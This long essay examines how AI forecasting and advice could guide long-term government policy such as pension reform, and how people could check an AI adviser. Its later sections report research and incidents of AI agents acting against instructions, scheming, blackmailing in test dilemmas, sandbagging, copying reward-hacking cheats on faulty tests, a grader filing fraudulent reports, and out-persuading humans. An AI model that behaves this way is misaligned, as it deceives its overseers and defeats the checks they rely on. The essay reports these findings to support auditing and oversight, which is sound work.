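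Rare payouts also make manipulation cheap. *Futarchy is parasitic* describes a company that wants a government contract and bids up the price of the option in which it wins. A coin decides 1 per cent of cases, and in the rest officials follow the price 80 per cent of the time. The company gets the contract this way about 79 per cent of the time and risks its bets only 0.5 per cent of the time, so it could stake nearly 160 times the contract's value and still break even on average. Honest traders could profit by betting against the company, but they would need a similar amount of money and would usually only get their stakes back.

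*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes to avoid random decisions by having experts forecast something that can be observed whatever the government decides. Before the government decides whether to raise the pension age, for example, they might forecast how many people in their late sixties will be healthy enough to work next year. The government could score these forecasts without raising the pension age, but it would have to work out for itself how health affects the results of the reform.

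### Bets that take decades to settle

All these designs assume that traders will eventually find out who was right. Hanson's *Hewitt on Futarchy* discusses an objection from Paul Hewitt, who doubts that a market based on 20 or more years of future statistics can be accurate when the government has to decide. The market might become accurate only near the end of that period, long after the policy was adopted.

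Waiting is also expensive. If a trader correctly believes that a contract on pensioners' incomes in 2075 is priced 10 per cent too low, buying it and holding it for 49 years would earn about 0.2 per cent a year, less than almost any other investment. *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* suggests paying traders in shares of an index fund, so that their money grows while they wait. This removes most of the cost of tying up money, but the reward for being right is still only 0.2 per cent a year on top of the fund's return, which would pay for very little research. AI could make the research cheaper, but the owners of AI traders would have to wait just as long for their returns.

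Markets could settle earlier on a surrogate index, but traders would then forecast the index, including its errors. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) discusses markets that settle without anyone checking the outcome. Traders in such a market have a reason to be honest only if they all start from the same beliefs and differ just in what they have learned since. That is unlikely for a question like how AI will affect work over the next fifty years.

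Traders can also sell their contracts long before 2075 and profit sooner if the price has risen. But a trader who plans to sell in 2030 has to forecast what other traders will believe then, which may have little to do with how pensioners will live in 2075.

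## How should a policy be chosen when its distant effects are uncertain?

Even with a perfect forecast of a pension reform's effects in 2075, a government would still have to decide how much weight to give those effects against the reform's costs today. Real forecasts will be uncertain, so the government also needs a rule for choosing between risky options and a way to change course later.

### What a distant benefit is worth today

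Governments usually weigh distant effects with a discount rate, one of the four numbers that Parson would leave to a democratic process. A benefit of £1,000,000 in fifty years counts as about £608,000 today at a rate of 1 per cent a year, but only about £87,000 at 5 per cent.

Economists often build the rate from the Ramsey formula, named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

- **r** is the discount rate.
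- **δ** (delta) is pure time preference, or how much less a benefit counts each year merely because it comes later.
- **g** is the yearly growth of average consumption per person.
- **η** (eta) is how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. If consumption doubles, an extra pound is worth 1/2^η as much, which is half as much when η is 1 and about 35 per cent as much when η is 1.5.

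If consumption grows by g a year, the value of an extra pound falls by about ηg a year, where η is the percentage fall in that value for each 1 per cent rise in consumption. The discount rate adds δ to this, because people prefer to have benefits sooner. The UK's official guidance, HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), sets δ at 0.5 per cent, η at 1 and g at 2 per cent. It adds 1 per cent for catastrophes and other risks that officials don't normally include in an appraisal, giving a total discount rate of 3.5 per cent.

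A better forecaster could improve the estimates of growth and risk, but δ, the rate of pure time preference, is an ethical choice. Some argue for setting it at zero because a pensioner in 2075 matters no less for having been born later. Others favor a positive rate because people prefer benefits sooner and an elected government may follow their preference, but the people who would lose from this can't vote yet. HM Treasury cites the Stern Review, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change, which concluded that pure time preference was indefensible for policies that irreversibly take a lot of wealth from future people.

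The value of η is partly a factual question, since researchers can study how well-being changes with income. It also reflects how much a society minds inequality between richer and poorer generations.

Forecasts of growth can change the answer a lot. If AI raised consumption growth to 5 per cent a year, the Treasury's formula would give a discount rate of 6.5 per cent, and the £1,000,000 would count as only about £43,000. The rate rises with growth because people in fifty years would be far richer and would need the money less. But the formula uses the average growth rate. If most of the gains went to a few owners of AI companies, a pensioner in 2075 might be no richer than one today, and an extra pound would matter just as much to them.

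### Rates that fall over time

Uncertainty about the right discount rate is a reason to use lower rates for more distant effects. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1 or 5 per cent, and will not change. The £1,000,000 in fifty years is then worth either £608,000 or £87,000 today, an average of about £348,000. A constant rate of 2.1 per cent would give the same value, even though the average of the two rates is 3 per cent. For a benefit in 200 years, the equivalent rate is only about 1.35 per cent, because the benefit is worth almost nothing at 5 per cent and nearly all of its average value comes from the possibility that the rate is 1 per cent.

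The Treasury therefore uses 3.5 per cent for the first 30 years, 3 per cent for years 31 to 75 and 2.5 per cent for years 76 to 125. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report that the Treasury commissioned, recommends a schedule that starts at 3 per cent and falls to 2.5 and then 2.25 per cent. It recommends cutting g to 1.5 per cent and raising η to 1.25. It also recommends a lower rate, starting at 1.5 per cent, for "social insurance" projects that bring the most benefit in a crisis, such as preparing for pandemics.

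| Schedule | Value today of £1,000,000 in fifty years |
|---|---|
| **HM Treasury, standard** | £197,300 |
| **HM Treasury, without pure time preference** | £247,900 |
| **Freeman and Groom, standard** | about £251,000 |
| **Freeman and Groom, social insurance** | about £524,000 |

A drawback of discount rates that fall over time is that a later government may cancel a plan that an earlier one approved. Suppose a plan will cost £400,000 in year 30 and bring £1,000,000 in year 60. On today's schedule, the rate between those years is 3 per cent, so the benefit is worth about £412,000 in year 30 and the plan passes. But if officials in year 30 restart the schedule, they will use 3.5 per cent, value the benefit at about £356,000 and cancel the plan. New information about growth could justify cancelling it, but in this example only the date has changed.

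The Treasury asks officials to test policies that last more than 50 years with and without pure time preference. Freeman and Groom would drop this test and have officials show the undiscounted benefits year by year, so that people can discuss fairness between generations separately. An AI adviser should do the same, because reporting only a single present value would make the ethical choice for the government.

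### The argument from cluelessness

Discounting requires a rough estimate of a policy's distant effects. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that nobody can make one. If the rightness of an action depends on all its consequences, and most of them cannot be foreseen, then consequences seem to give people almost no guidance.

In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves uses the example of someone who stops to help an old lady across a road to illustrate the problem. This delays other people by a few seconds, which affects when some of them conceive a child, and so which child they have. Everything that child and its descendants do is then a consequence of the help.

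The number of people whose existence depends on the delay grows with each generation, so such effects do not fade over time. The good and bad effects also don't reliably cancel out. If each effect adds or subtracts one unit at random, the total is typically about 8 units above or below zero after 100 effects, and about 80 after 10,000.

The unforeseeable effects do cancel in expectation, however. Helping the old lady is just as likely to lead to a future dictator as walking past her, so the foreseeable effects decide which action has the higher expected value. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and considers it harmless.

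Lenman objects that this reasoning needs a principle of indifference, which treats possibilities as equally likely when no evidence favours any of them. The principle can contradict itself, because it gives a book of unknown colour a 1/2 chance of being red if the options are "red" and "not red", but a smaller chance if the options are red, blue, green and so on. Greaves replies that some restricted version must be right, because medical statistics relies on one. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the simple cases are not so easy to defend.

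Complex cluelessness is harder to dismiss. It arises when there are reasons to think one option will have systematically better distant effects, other reasons to think it will have worse ones, and no clear way to weigh them. Giving out bed nets saves children from malaria, for example, but it may also change the size of the population for generations, and there are serious arguments about whether that is good or bad. Greaves thinks any large government decision is like this. Raising the pension age might pay for better schools, but it might also leave fewer grandparents free to look after children, so some couples might have smaller families.

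Greaves suggests that people in this position should hold a range of probabilities instead of one. If one option is better on some of these probabilities and worse on others, there may be no definite answer about which to choose. But people choose careers in the same position without being paralysed, and Greaves leaves open how deep the problem is.

Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, replies that the worry is manageable for attempts to do good in the near term. Friederich distinguishes sensitive causes, which work only if countless other details are right, from insensitive ones, which work in many circumstances, such as smoking as a cause of cancer. In the old lady example, the effect on who is born is sensitive, while complex cluelessness typically involves effects that may be insensitive. Friederich also argues that attempts to shape the distant future directly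 don't avoid complex cluelessness, because they are especially likely to backfire.

A better forecaster would hardly help in the simple cases, because it would have to predict the timing of every conception. Hájek (2024) argues in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* that there may be no fact to predict about exactly which children would have been born if you had gone to the pub instead of helping, only various chances.

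Better forecasts could help much more with complex cases. Insensitive effects tend to recur, so an AI system could look for them in the records of countries that have already raised their pension ages. It might find that the effect on births was small enough for the government to ignore. If the effect was large, people would still have to decide whether a smaller population was better or worse.

### How long an effect lasts

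A policy's good effects may also disappear before they add up to much. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney, 2023) models this for longtermism, the view that what people should do depends mainly on effects in the far future. It compares spending $1 million on a health programme in poor countries, which would add about 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it on research that makes civilisation slightly more likely to survive the next thousand years.

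If people never settle other stars, the expected value of the research is

*p* × *v* × ∫₀ᵀ e^(−*kt*) d*t*

Here *p* is the increase in the probability of survival, *v* is the value of civilisation per year, *T* is how long Earth stays habitable, and *k* is the rate of events that eliminate the difference. Such an event might be a later catastrophe that destroys civilisation anyway, or the rise of a new civilisation after the old one dies out.

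Tarsney uses cautious figures, with *p* at 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ and *v* at 6 billion years of healthy life. Each year that the difference lasts is then worth 0.00012 healthy years, so the difference would have to last about 83 million years on average to match the health programme, which requires *k* to be below about 0.000000012 a year. If people settle other stars, there is much more to gain, and *k* only has to be below about 0.000135, or one such event every 7,400 years.

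Uncertainty about these figures favours the research. Even if the chance of settlement is only one in a thousand, and the chance that *k* would then be a millionth or less is also only one in a thousand, the research is worth at least 47 times as much as the health programme. Tarsney finds this uncomfortable because the decision depends on tiny probabilities of enormous gains, and many people doubt that anyone should choose that way.

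The same reasoning applies to ordinary policies over much shorter periods. Suppose a reform is worth £1 billion a year and has a 2 per cent chance of repeal each year. It will last 50 years on average and bring £50 billion before discounting. But if a later government would have adopted it anyway, with a 3 per cent chance each year, the benefit of adopting it now rather than leaving it to others ends at a total rate of 5 per cent a year and comes to only £20 billion.

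A better forecaster could find reforms that would last and that nobody else was likely to adopt. Tarsney argues that someone who knew the true probability of every outcome could almost certainly improve the far future, perhaps by writing a book of instructions that included enough scientific discoveries to persuade people to follow it. No AI system has shown anything like that ability, and there is little evidence on forecasts even 25 years ahead.

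### Two rules for an uncertain choice

Suppose a government is choosing between two pension reforms. Policy A works very well if there are plenty of jobs for older workers and fails if there aren't. Policy B does fairly well in both cases. Forecasters give a 60 per cent chance that jobs will be plentiful.

| | Jobs plentiful (60%) | Jobs scarce (40%) | Expected value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
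| **Policy A** | 100 | 0 | 60 | 50 |
| **Policy B** | 60 | 50 | 56 | 40 |

A government that maximizes expected value, the average of the results weighted by their probabilities, picks A. Regret is the gap between what a policy brings and what the best policy would have brought in the same circumstances. If jobs are scarce, A brings 0 when B would have brought 50, so A's regret is 50. If jobs are plentiful, B's regret is 40. A government that minimizes its largest possible regret therefore picks B.

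Expected value is the better guide when the probabilities are reliable. A has the higher expected value only if the chance of plentiful jobs is above 5/9 (about 56 per cent). If good forecasters' estimates range from 50 to 70 per cent, either policy could have the higher expected value, as in complex cluelessness, and B's safer results are a good reason to choose it. If a better forecaster could narrow the range to between 58 and 62 per cent, A would clearly have the higher expected value.

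The regret rule ignores probabilities, so it would still pick B even if jobs were 99 per cent certain to be plentiful. Its choice can also depend on options that nobody wants. Suppose someone adds policy C, which brings 130 if jobs are plentiful and −100 if they are scarce. B's largest regret rises to 70, while A's stays at 50 and C's is 150, so the government switches from B to A. An AI system that drew up the list of options could steer the decision this way without changing any forecasts.

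### Policies that can change course

A government doesn't have to choose once and for all. An adaptive policy includes a plan for its own revision. For a higher pension age, the plan might have four parts:

- **Early indicators:** the government tracks employment and health among people in their early sixties.
- **Triggers:** if employment in that group falls below a set level for two years, the next rise in the pension age stops automatically.
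- **An expiry date:** the schedule of rises ends after 15 years unless parliament renews it.
- **Staged adoption:** the age rises by a few months at a time, according to date of birth.

Staging also produces evidence. People born just before and just after a cut-off date are much alike but have different pension ages, so researchers can compare how long they work. The comparison won't show how the whole reform affects the economy.

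Scheduling reviews of a policy does not stop a new administration from withdrawing it, as happened with US guidance on discount rates. In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget cut its default discount rate from 3 to 2 per cent and planned to update it every three years. Agencies began applying the new guidance to proposed regulations in March 2024. But the office withdrew the guidance in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* recounts, so the first update never came.

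The UK has had the opposite problem. The Treasury assumed 2 per cent growth in 2003 and still did in February 2026, although growth averaged about 1.7 per cent a year from 1996 to 2016. Freeman and Groom call the figure out of date and propose a review at least every five years, or sooner if the OBR's growth forecasts change substantially or the discount rate moves far from the yields on inflation-linked government bonds.

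Flexibility has drawbacks. It makes retirement saving harder to plan, so the triggers should be public and people should have several years' notice of any change. A good policy with an expiry date can lapse because parliament is too busy or divided to renew it. Officials may manipulate an indicator once a decision depends on it.

### When to wait

Keeping options open is worthwhile if the government will learn something that could change its decision, and if waiting does less harm than that knowledge does good. In the example above, a government that could wait until it knew whether jobs were plentiful would choose A in one case and B in the other. Its expected value would be 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 = 80, compared with 60 for choosing A now. It should therefore wait if the delay reduces this value by less than 20.

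Early indicators are rarely that reliable. If they are right 80 per cent of the time, the expected value of waiting for them falls to about 71, so waiting adds only about 11. If each year of delay subtracts 1, the government can wait ten years for the indicators and still gain. If each year subtracts 3, it should wait no more than three years.

Making a policy reversible can be better than delaying it. Suppose the government adopts A now and can switch to B if jobs turn out scarce, getting 40 instead of the 50 it would have got by starting with B. The expected value is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 40 = 76. This is better than waiting for a certain answer if the delay would lose more than 4. But some policies can't be undone, especially if they let those in power entrench themselves. A longer wait is easier to justify for these policies.

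Deciding now is better than waiting when the costs of delay grow faster than knowledge does. For example, the OBR estimates that each year's delay in raising the pension age costs £6 billion. Waiting can also remove options, since a worker who learns at 64 that the pension age will rise has little time to save. If the useful evidence won't arrive until the 2070s, a government that waits for it has chosen to keep the current policy until then.

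Better long-range forecasts would make waiting less valuable, because the government would have less to learn by waiting. While long-range forecasts remain poor, an adaptive policy depends more on its indicators and triggers. If one AI system recommends the policy, reads the indicators and judges when to revise the policy, a mistake in that system could affect all three tasks.

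## How could people check a coordinating system and its advice?

Before a government relied on an AI system to plan a pension reform and decide when to revise it, people would have to check four separate things. A system could pass three checks and still do harm by failing the fourth.

| What to check | Example of a failure | Main method | What stays unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Identity:** the approved system is the one running | The supplier swaps in a cheaper model | Secure hardware that identifies the software | Whether the approved system is any good |
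| **Inputs:** the system has true information | A ministry overstates how many older people have jobs | Comparing separate records, some of them confidential | Events that nobody recorded |
| **Aim:** the system pursues the goal it was given | The system hides a mistake to protect its rating | Tests of behaviour and audits of training | Behaviour in situations unlike the tests |
| **Advice:** the recommendation is sound | An honest system with true data misjudges the demand for older workers | Early predictions, step-by-step checks and second opinions | Effects that take decades to appear |

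### Is it the approved system?

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. The chip calculates and signs a fingerprint of the software inside, which changes if anyone alters that software. A government could compare this fingerprint with that of the system it approved. This process is called attestation. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues propose also running safety tests inside an enclave, so that users could confirm they were using the model that had passed.

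Enclaves also help with a problem in testing. Evaluators want to keep their questions secret, because a developer that saw them could train its model to pass. The developer wants to keep its model secret too. In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model, which protected both. One of its partners was AVERI, an institute that works on auditing AI. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how the test worked:

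1. Google and AVERI approved the code that would run in the enclave, and the hardware confirmed that this code was running.
2. Google supplied its model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and AVERI supplied the questions, both in encrypted form.
3. The enclave put the questions to the model without showing either side the other's material.
4. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers, then sent Google a confidential report.

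An earlier demonstration, in 2024, used the old model GPT-2 as a stand-in. This time, both sides protected genuinely confidential material, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The computing overhead was probably below 5 per cent, and most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review.

The pilot still required some trust in Google, because AVERI could not inspect all the code and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. The model was also small enough to run on one chip, while a system that coordinated a society would probably need many. A government could insist on an independent signer, but even perfect attestation would only show that the software was the approved version.

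### Are its inputs true?

An approved system will give bad advice if someone feeds it false figures. Officials can catch some errors by comparing records that different people keep for different reasons, such as tax returns and employers' surveys. This is harder when the records are secret. In the mackerel dispute, for example, a fleet's logs could help prove what it caught, but they would also reveal where it finds fish.

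One possible solution is confidential monitoring, in which an AI intermediary checks whether one party is keeping an agreement without revealing that party's secrets to the other. In Forethought's version, two fleets would jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it would answer, such as whether fleet A had kept to its quota. The auditor would read all of A's logs and sales records and request anything that seemed missing. It would report its answer to both fleets, along with how good its access was and whether anyone seemed to have tried to mislead it. It would then delete A's data.

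For this to work, both fleets must be able to confirm that the auditor is the system they chose and that it can't leak or keep the data. They must also limit the questions, because the answers can reveal secrets too. Twenty yes-or-no questions can distinguish more than a million possibilities, enough to locate a fishing ground.

The hardest requirement is that the records be genuine and complete. If A's crews land fish at night and write nothing down, even a perfect reading of A's files won't reveal the catch. Forethought suggests building prototypes that try to detect whether they are in a counterfeit environment, and imagines robot inspectors that might one day visit offices and interview staff. It suggests trying the idea first on legal and financial audits and on supply chains.

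ARIA, a British research funding agency, is paying for a programme of work on some of the necessary technology. Obadia (2026), who wrote the programme's thesis, envisages AI agents that negotiate and verify on people's behalf while keeping their information private. According to ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, a public testing ground for such agents will open in early 2027.

Similar tools could check a government's own claims. Forethought describes an AI system that compares a ministry's public statements with its internal records and reports mismatches to an oversight body. Even a fairly accurate system would raise many false alarms. Suppose 100 of a ministry's 10,000 statements are misleading, and the system catches 90 of them but also flags 2 per cent of the honest ones. The 198 false alarms would make up more than two-thirds of the flags. People would have to review the flags before publishing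 them, and the ministry would need a chance to reply.

### Does it pursue the stated aim?

Nobody can yet inspect a large AI model and reliably tell what its aims are. Developers mostly infer them from its behaviour, and some of that behaviour was worrying in 2026.

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its AI agents acted against instructions or without permission. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In two cases, the agent's written reasoning included doubts about whether the action was ethical or permitted, but the agent went ahead. An AI adviser may therefore recognise a rule without reliably following it.

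These cases can't show how common such behaviour is. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* notes that OpenAI itself warned against using its first six reports to judge this. The true number could be higher, since the company acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders reported them. In CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*, an industry analyst welcomes the disclosures but points out that the process is internal and voluntary.

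Training can reduce misbehaviour a lot. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports on tests for covert actions, defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. Teaching the o3 model to reason about rules against scheming before it acted cut the rate of these actions from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But a few serious failures remained, and some of the improvement may have come from the model recognising that it was being tested.

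A low rate of misbehaviour on a test is more reassuring if the training that produced it also improves behaviour elsewhere. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's study of this in older Claude models. The tests put a model in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmail. Training the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI system behaved well reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the good behaviour, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with more examples to about 1 per cent.

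The researchers then trained the model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. This worked equally well with about a twenty-eighth as much text, even though the model no longer faced the dilemmas itself. The model trained this way also did best on a separate assessment of its behaviour. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about AI systems behaving well cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

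This is evidence that good behaviour can carry over to new situations, as it would have to in a system that advised governments for decades. But the tests were short and fictional, and Anthropic was studying its own models. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on dilemmas like those in the test could improve the score without improving the results of separate audits. A government that knew only the test score might therefore trust a system that had barely changed.

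Outside auditors could look for this problem, though they would also make mistakes. The UK's AI Security Institute had one team train five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests, and had another team try to identify those models using ten detection methods. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* reports that further training on a single correct answer consistently brought out the hidden ability. But this training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an auditor who treated any improvement as proof of deceit would wrongly accuse some of them.

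Auditors may also need to see how a developer trained its model. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes a proposal from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. Under the proposal, outsiders could examine unfinished versions of a model, its training data and the developer's response to warning signs. Apollo is concerned that deceptive tendencies may appear during training and be hidden by the time of release. Outsiders still rarely get this kind of access. When three outside researchers investigated an incident at OpenAI in summer 2026, the agreed terms excluded examining how the behaviour had arisen in training.

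From 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers to commission independent audits and publish summaries of them. An auditor that depends on a developer for its income has a reason to be lenient. AVERI refuses cash from leading AI companies but accepts computing credits from several of them, including Google DeepMind. Its director, Miles Brundage, has suggested a rule under which companies pay for audits but don't choose the auditor.

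### Why a track record comes too late

A system with the right aim can still give bad advice. The natural way to judge an adviser is by its past results, but this takes a lot of cases. Suppose a system has made 300 independent recommendations and none has failed. If its true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of such a perfect record would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or just under 5 per cent, and it would be smaller still at any higher failure rate. The government can therefore be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, it would need about 3,000 cases without a failure.

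Fifty-year policies can't provide these cases in time. A government that adopted ten a year would take thirty years to adopt 300, then wait another fifty for the last results. By then it would have replaced the system many times, so the first version's record would be weak evidence about the latest one. Officials would also have to agree on which policies had failed, and that depends on what would have happened without those policies.

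The cases also wouldn't be independent, because one war or new technology could ruin many policies at once. If the 300 policies fell into ten groups, and the policies in each group succeeded or failed together, a perfect record would provide only as much evidence as ten independent successes. The government could then be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate was below 26 per cent.

Short tasks, such as the questions on ForecastBench, provide far more cases, but success over months may not carry over to decades.

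### Checking the advice in smaller pieces

A government can start checking the system's advice sooner if the system also predicts intermediate results. Suppose it recommends a higher pension age because it predicts that most of the people affected will keep working. It predicts that employment among 66-year-olds will rise by 6 percentage points within two years. A rival analysis predicts a rise of 2 points, with many of them claiming sickness benefits instead. If employment rises by 6 points, and that result was four times as likely under the system's explanation as under the rival's, someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should now give the system's an 80 per cent chance.

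AI systems can already make some useful predictions of this kind. In Vivalt's test, described earlier, GPT-6 Astra forecast the results of recent economic studies with fairly small errors. But early results can't show which of two analyses is right if the analyses differ only in their later predictions, for example if they agree about 2029 but disagree about 2060.

For the later effects, people can break the system's argument into steps and check each one. The case for a higher pension age might have four:

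- Most people in their late sixties will be healthy enough to work.
- Employers will keep them or hire them.
- Other benefits for those who can't work will cost less than the reform saves.
- Later governments will keep the new pension age.

Doctors could examine the first claim and labour economists the second, without either group having to judge the whole plan. The list also shows how uncertainty accumulates. If each step has a 90 per cent chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. Some steps will be hard to check, since no expert can say what a government will do in 2050.

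This is slower than letting a minister question the system until its answers seem convincing, but AI systems are now so persuasive that being convinced is a poor test of truth. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people in the UK. In one, people discussed a policy by text with an AI system or an elite debater. The debaters, some of them world champions, had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours on paid research. They moved people's views by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more.

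The effect extended from opinions to actions. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity after a conversation. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and an AI system raised it by 21.3 pence.

The advantage seems to come from the amount of information the AI systems provide. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited one system to messages of human length, sent at human speed, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters with extra coaching. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people could hardly tell them apart. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated only weakly (0.05) with people's sense that it had lied or made things up.

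The participants were online volunteers talking to strangers, so a minister with expert staff might be harder to mislead. But knowing more about the issue helped only a little. The AI systems' advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little and 5.4 among those who knew more.

Waiting before a decision would weaken the effect. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a delay would presumably weaken the influence of good arguments as well as bad ones, so the government would still have to check the claims. It could have the system write a short list of its claims, with the evidence for each, and give the list to people who had not taken part in the conversation.

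### Asking another AI system

Few governments have enough experts to check every step of every plan, so they might have a second AI system do some of the checking. How much this helps depends on whether the two systems make different mistakes. Suppose each is wrong about 10 per cent of yes-or-no questions. If their mistakes are independent, they are both wrong 1 per cent of the time, and when they agree, their answer is wrong about 1.2 per cent of the time.

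Systems that learned from much the same text will probably share many mistakes. Suppose two systems each get 10 per cent of yes-or-no questions wrong, and the second is wrong in 60 per cent of the cases where the first is wrong. When they agree, their answer is still wrong about 6.5 per cent of the time, only a modest improvement on one system alone. A government could get more from the comparison by using systems from different developers, along with a simple statistical model. Even if agreement was not very reassuring, experts could start by checking the questions on which the systems disagreed.

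The systems should also answer before they see one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), AI agents worked on programming problems that each included a faulty test, so that correct code would fail. They were not allowed to tailor their code to the test, but they could report the fault. When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams with a shared record of past work, 94 per cent of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

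Checking the agents' identity would not have revealed the cheating, because the model was the same whether they cheated or not. Testing them one at a time would have made them look far more trustworthy than they were in a group. This matters for any design in which thousands of AI delegates or government agents share records. If one regional office's system found a way to count older workers that made its results look better, and head office accepted it, other offices' systems might copy it.

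The models differed a lot, which supports using models from several developers. Most agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna copied accepted cheats, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so a model's developer doesn't reliably predict whether it will copy cheats.

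These results may not apply to government, because all the tasks were in programming and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but on the next one all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes bad behaviour spreading among agents outside such experiments, but says the strength of the effect is unclear. In one incident, the agents may have found the others' messages only because they were already looking for ways to cheat.

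A second system can also criticise the first one's advice instead of producing its own. Vaid tested a simple version of this, in which an AI reviewer read each piece of code and accepted or rejected it. The reviewer was very accurate and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Nearly all the cheats were labelled "rejected" in the shared record, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them there cheated as well. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected work from the record would help.

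Criticism worked much better when it explained the problem and came early. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected and the record didn't say whether a cheat had been accepted. The number fell to 12 after one warning from an honest agent, and to 2 after two warnings. But once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning. A government would therefore do well to collect criticisms of a plan before any official or automated check approves it.

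Critics can be unreliable too. In one of OpenAI's published cases, an AI grader inconsistently marked answers that another model had obtained by improper means. In another case, a grader tried to submit fraudulent reports about an evaluation. Forlini quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as explaining that when a scoring program misses a cheat, it rewards the cheat and makes cheating more likely next time. If developers trained an AI adviser to win a critic's approval, the adviser might learn to exploit whatever the critic overlooked.

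A government could measure some of a critic's weaknesses by giving it plans with deliberate mistakes. If the critic found 40 out of 50, officials could expect it to miss about a fifth of similar mistakes in real plans. They could also require every criticism to point to something a person could verify, such as a wrong figure or a missing group of workers, so that a system couldn't win just by being more persuasive. But people can plant only the kinds of mistakes they know about, and a fifty-year plan may fail because of one that neither they nor the critic has thought of.

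## What happens to accountability, consent and power when machines decide?

When a mistake gets past every check, the people it harms need someone who can admit it and put it right. Admitting mistakes and putting them right took years in the Netherlands and Australia, where governments used software to look for benefit fraud and overpayments.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Since 2005 the Dutch tax authority has paid parents an allowance towards childcare costs. About 583,000 households received it when Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the country's data protection authority, investigated. In 2013 the media exposed a Bulgarian gang that had claimed other benefits with fake addresses. Ministers demanded tougher action against fraud, and the tax authority began using software called a risk-classification model.

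The House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of an official inquiry, describes how the model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and used several dozen indicators to pick out suspicious ones. One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, which the data protection authority found discriminatory. Officials then checked the selected applications by hand. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021), the tax authority suspended payments to the parents the model selected.

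Officials decided what to do about errors they found in the cases the model selected for checking. They reclaimed the whole year's allowance if a signature was missing or a parent had paid too little of their own share. For example, a family that had received €12,000 but underpaid its nursery by €300 would have to repay all €12,000, even though it had already spent the money on childcare. If officials suspected malice or gross negligence, they also refused a repayment plan based on what the family could afford. The family in this example would then have to pay €500 a month for two years, and could lose its car or home if it didn't. Officials rejected about two-thirds of requests for such plans on these grounds.

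No law clearly required this "all or nothing" approach. In 2009 the government's lawyer advised that the tax authority could reclaim less and should judge each case on its merits. The lawyer also called the strict approach "arguable", and the tax authority chose it. Parliament had made matters worse by passing the original law without a hardship clause for extreme cases. The cabinet had argued that exceptions would slow a system that needed to run like a machine.

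Officials also treated parents as groups. When they suspected a childcare agency of fraud, they stopped payments to all its clients before investigating any of them individually. Senior officials described the approach as "80% wrong/20% correct" but had no data to support these figures.

Discrimination also occurred outside the model. Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, reports that in 2014 the odds of selection by the model were 8.4 times as high for people of foreign descent as for others, and the odds of investigation by the special anti-fraud team were 16.1 times as high. The figures don't show why, and the team may have picked agencies whose clients had similar backgrounds. But they suggest that removing the model would not have removed the problem. NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023) reports that the National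 Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, told a later inquiry that "they were not automated decisions".

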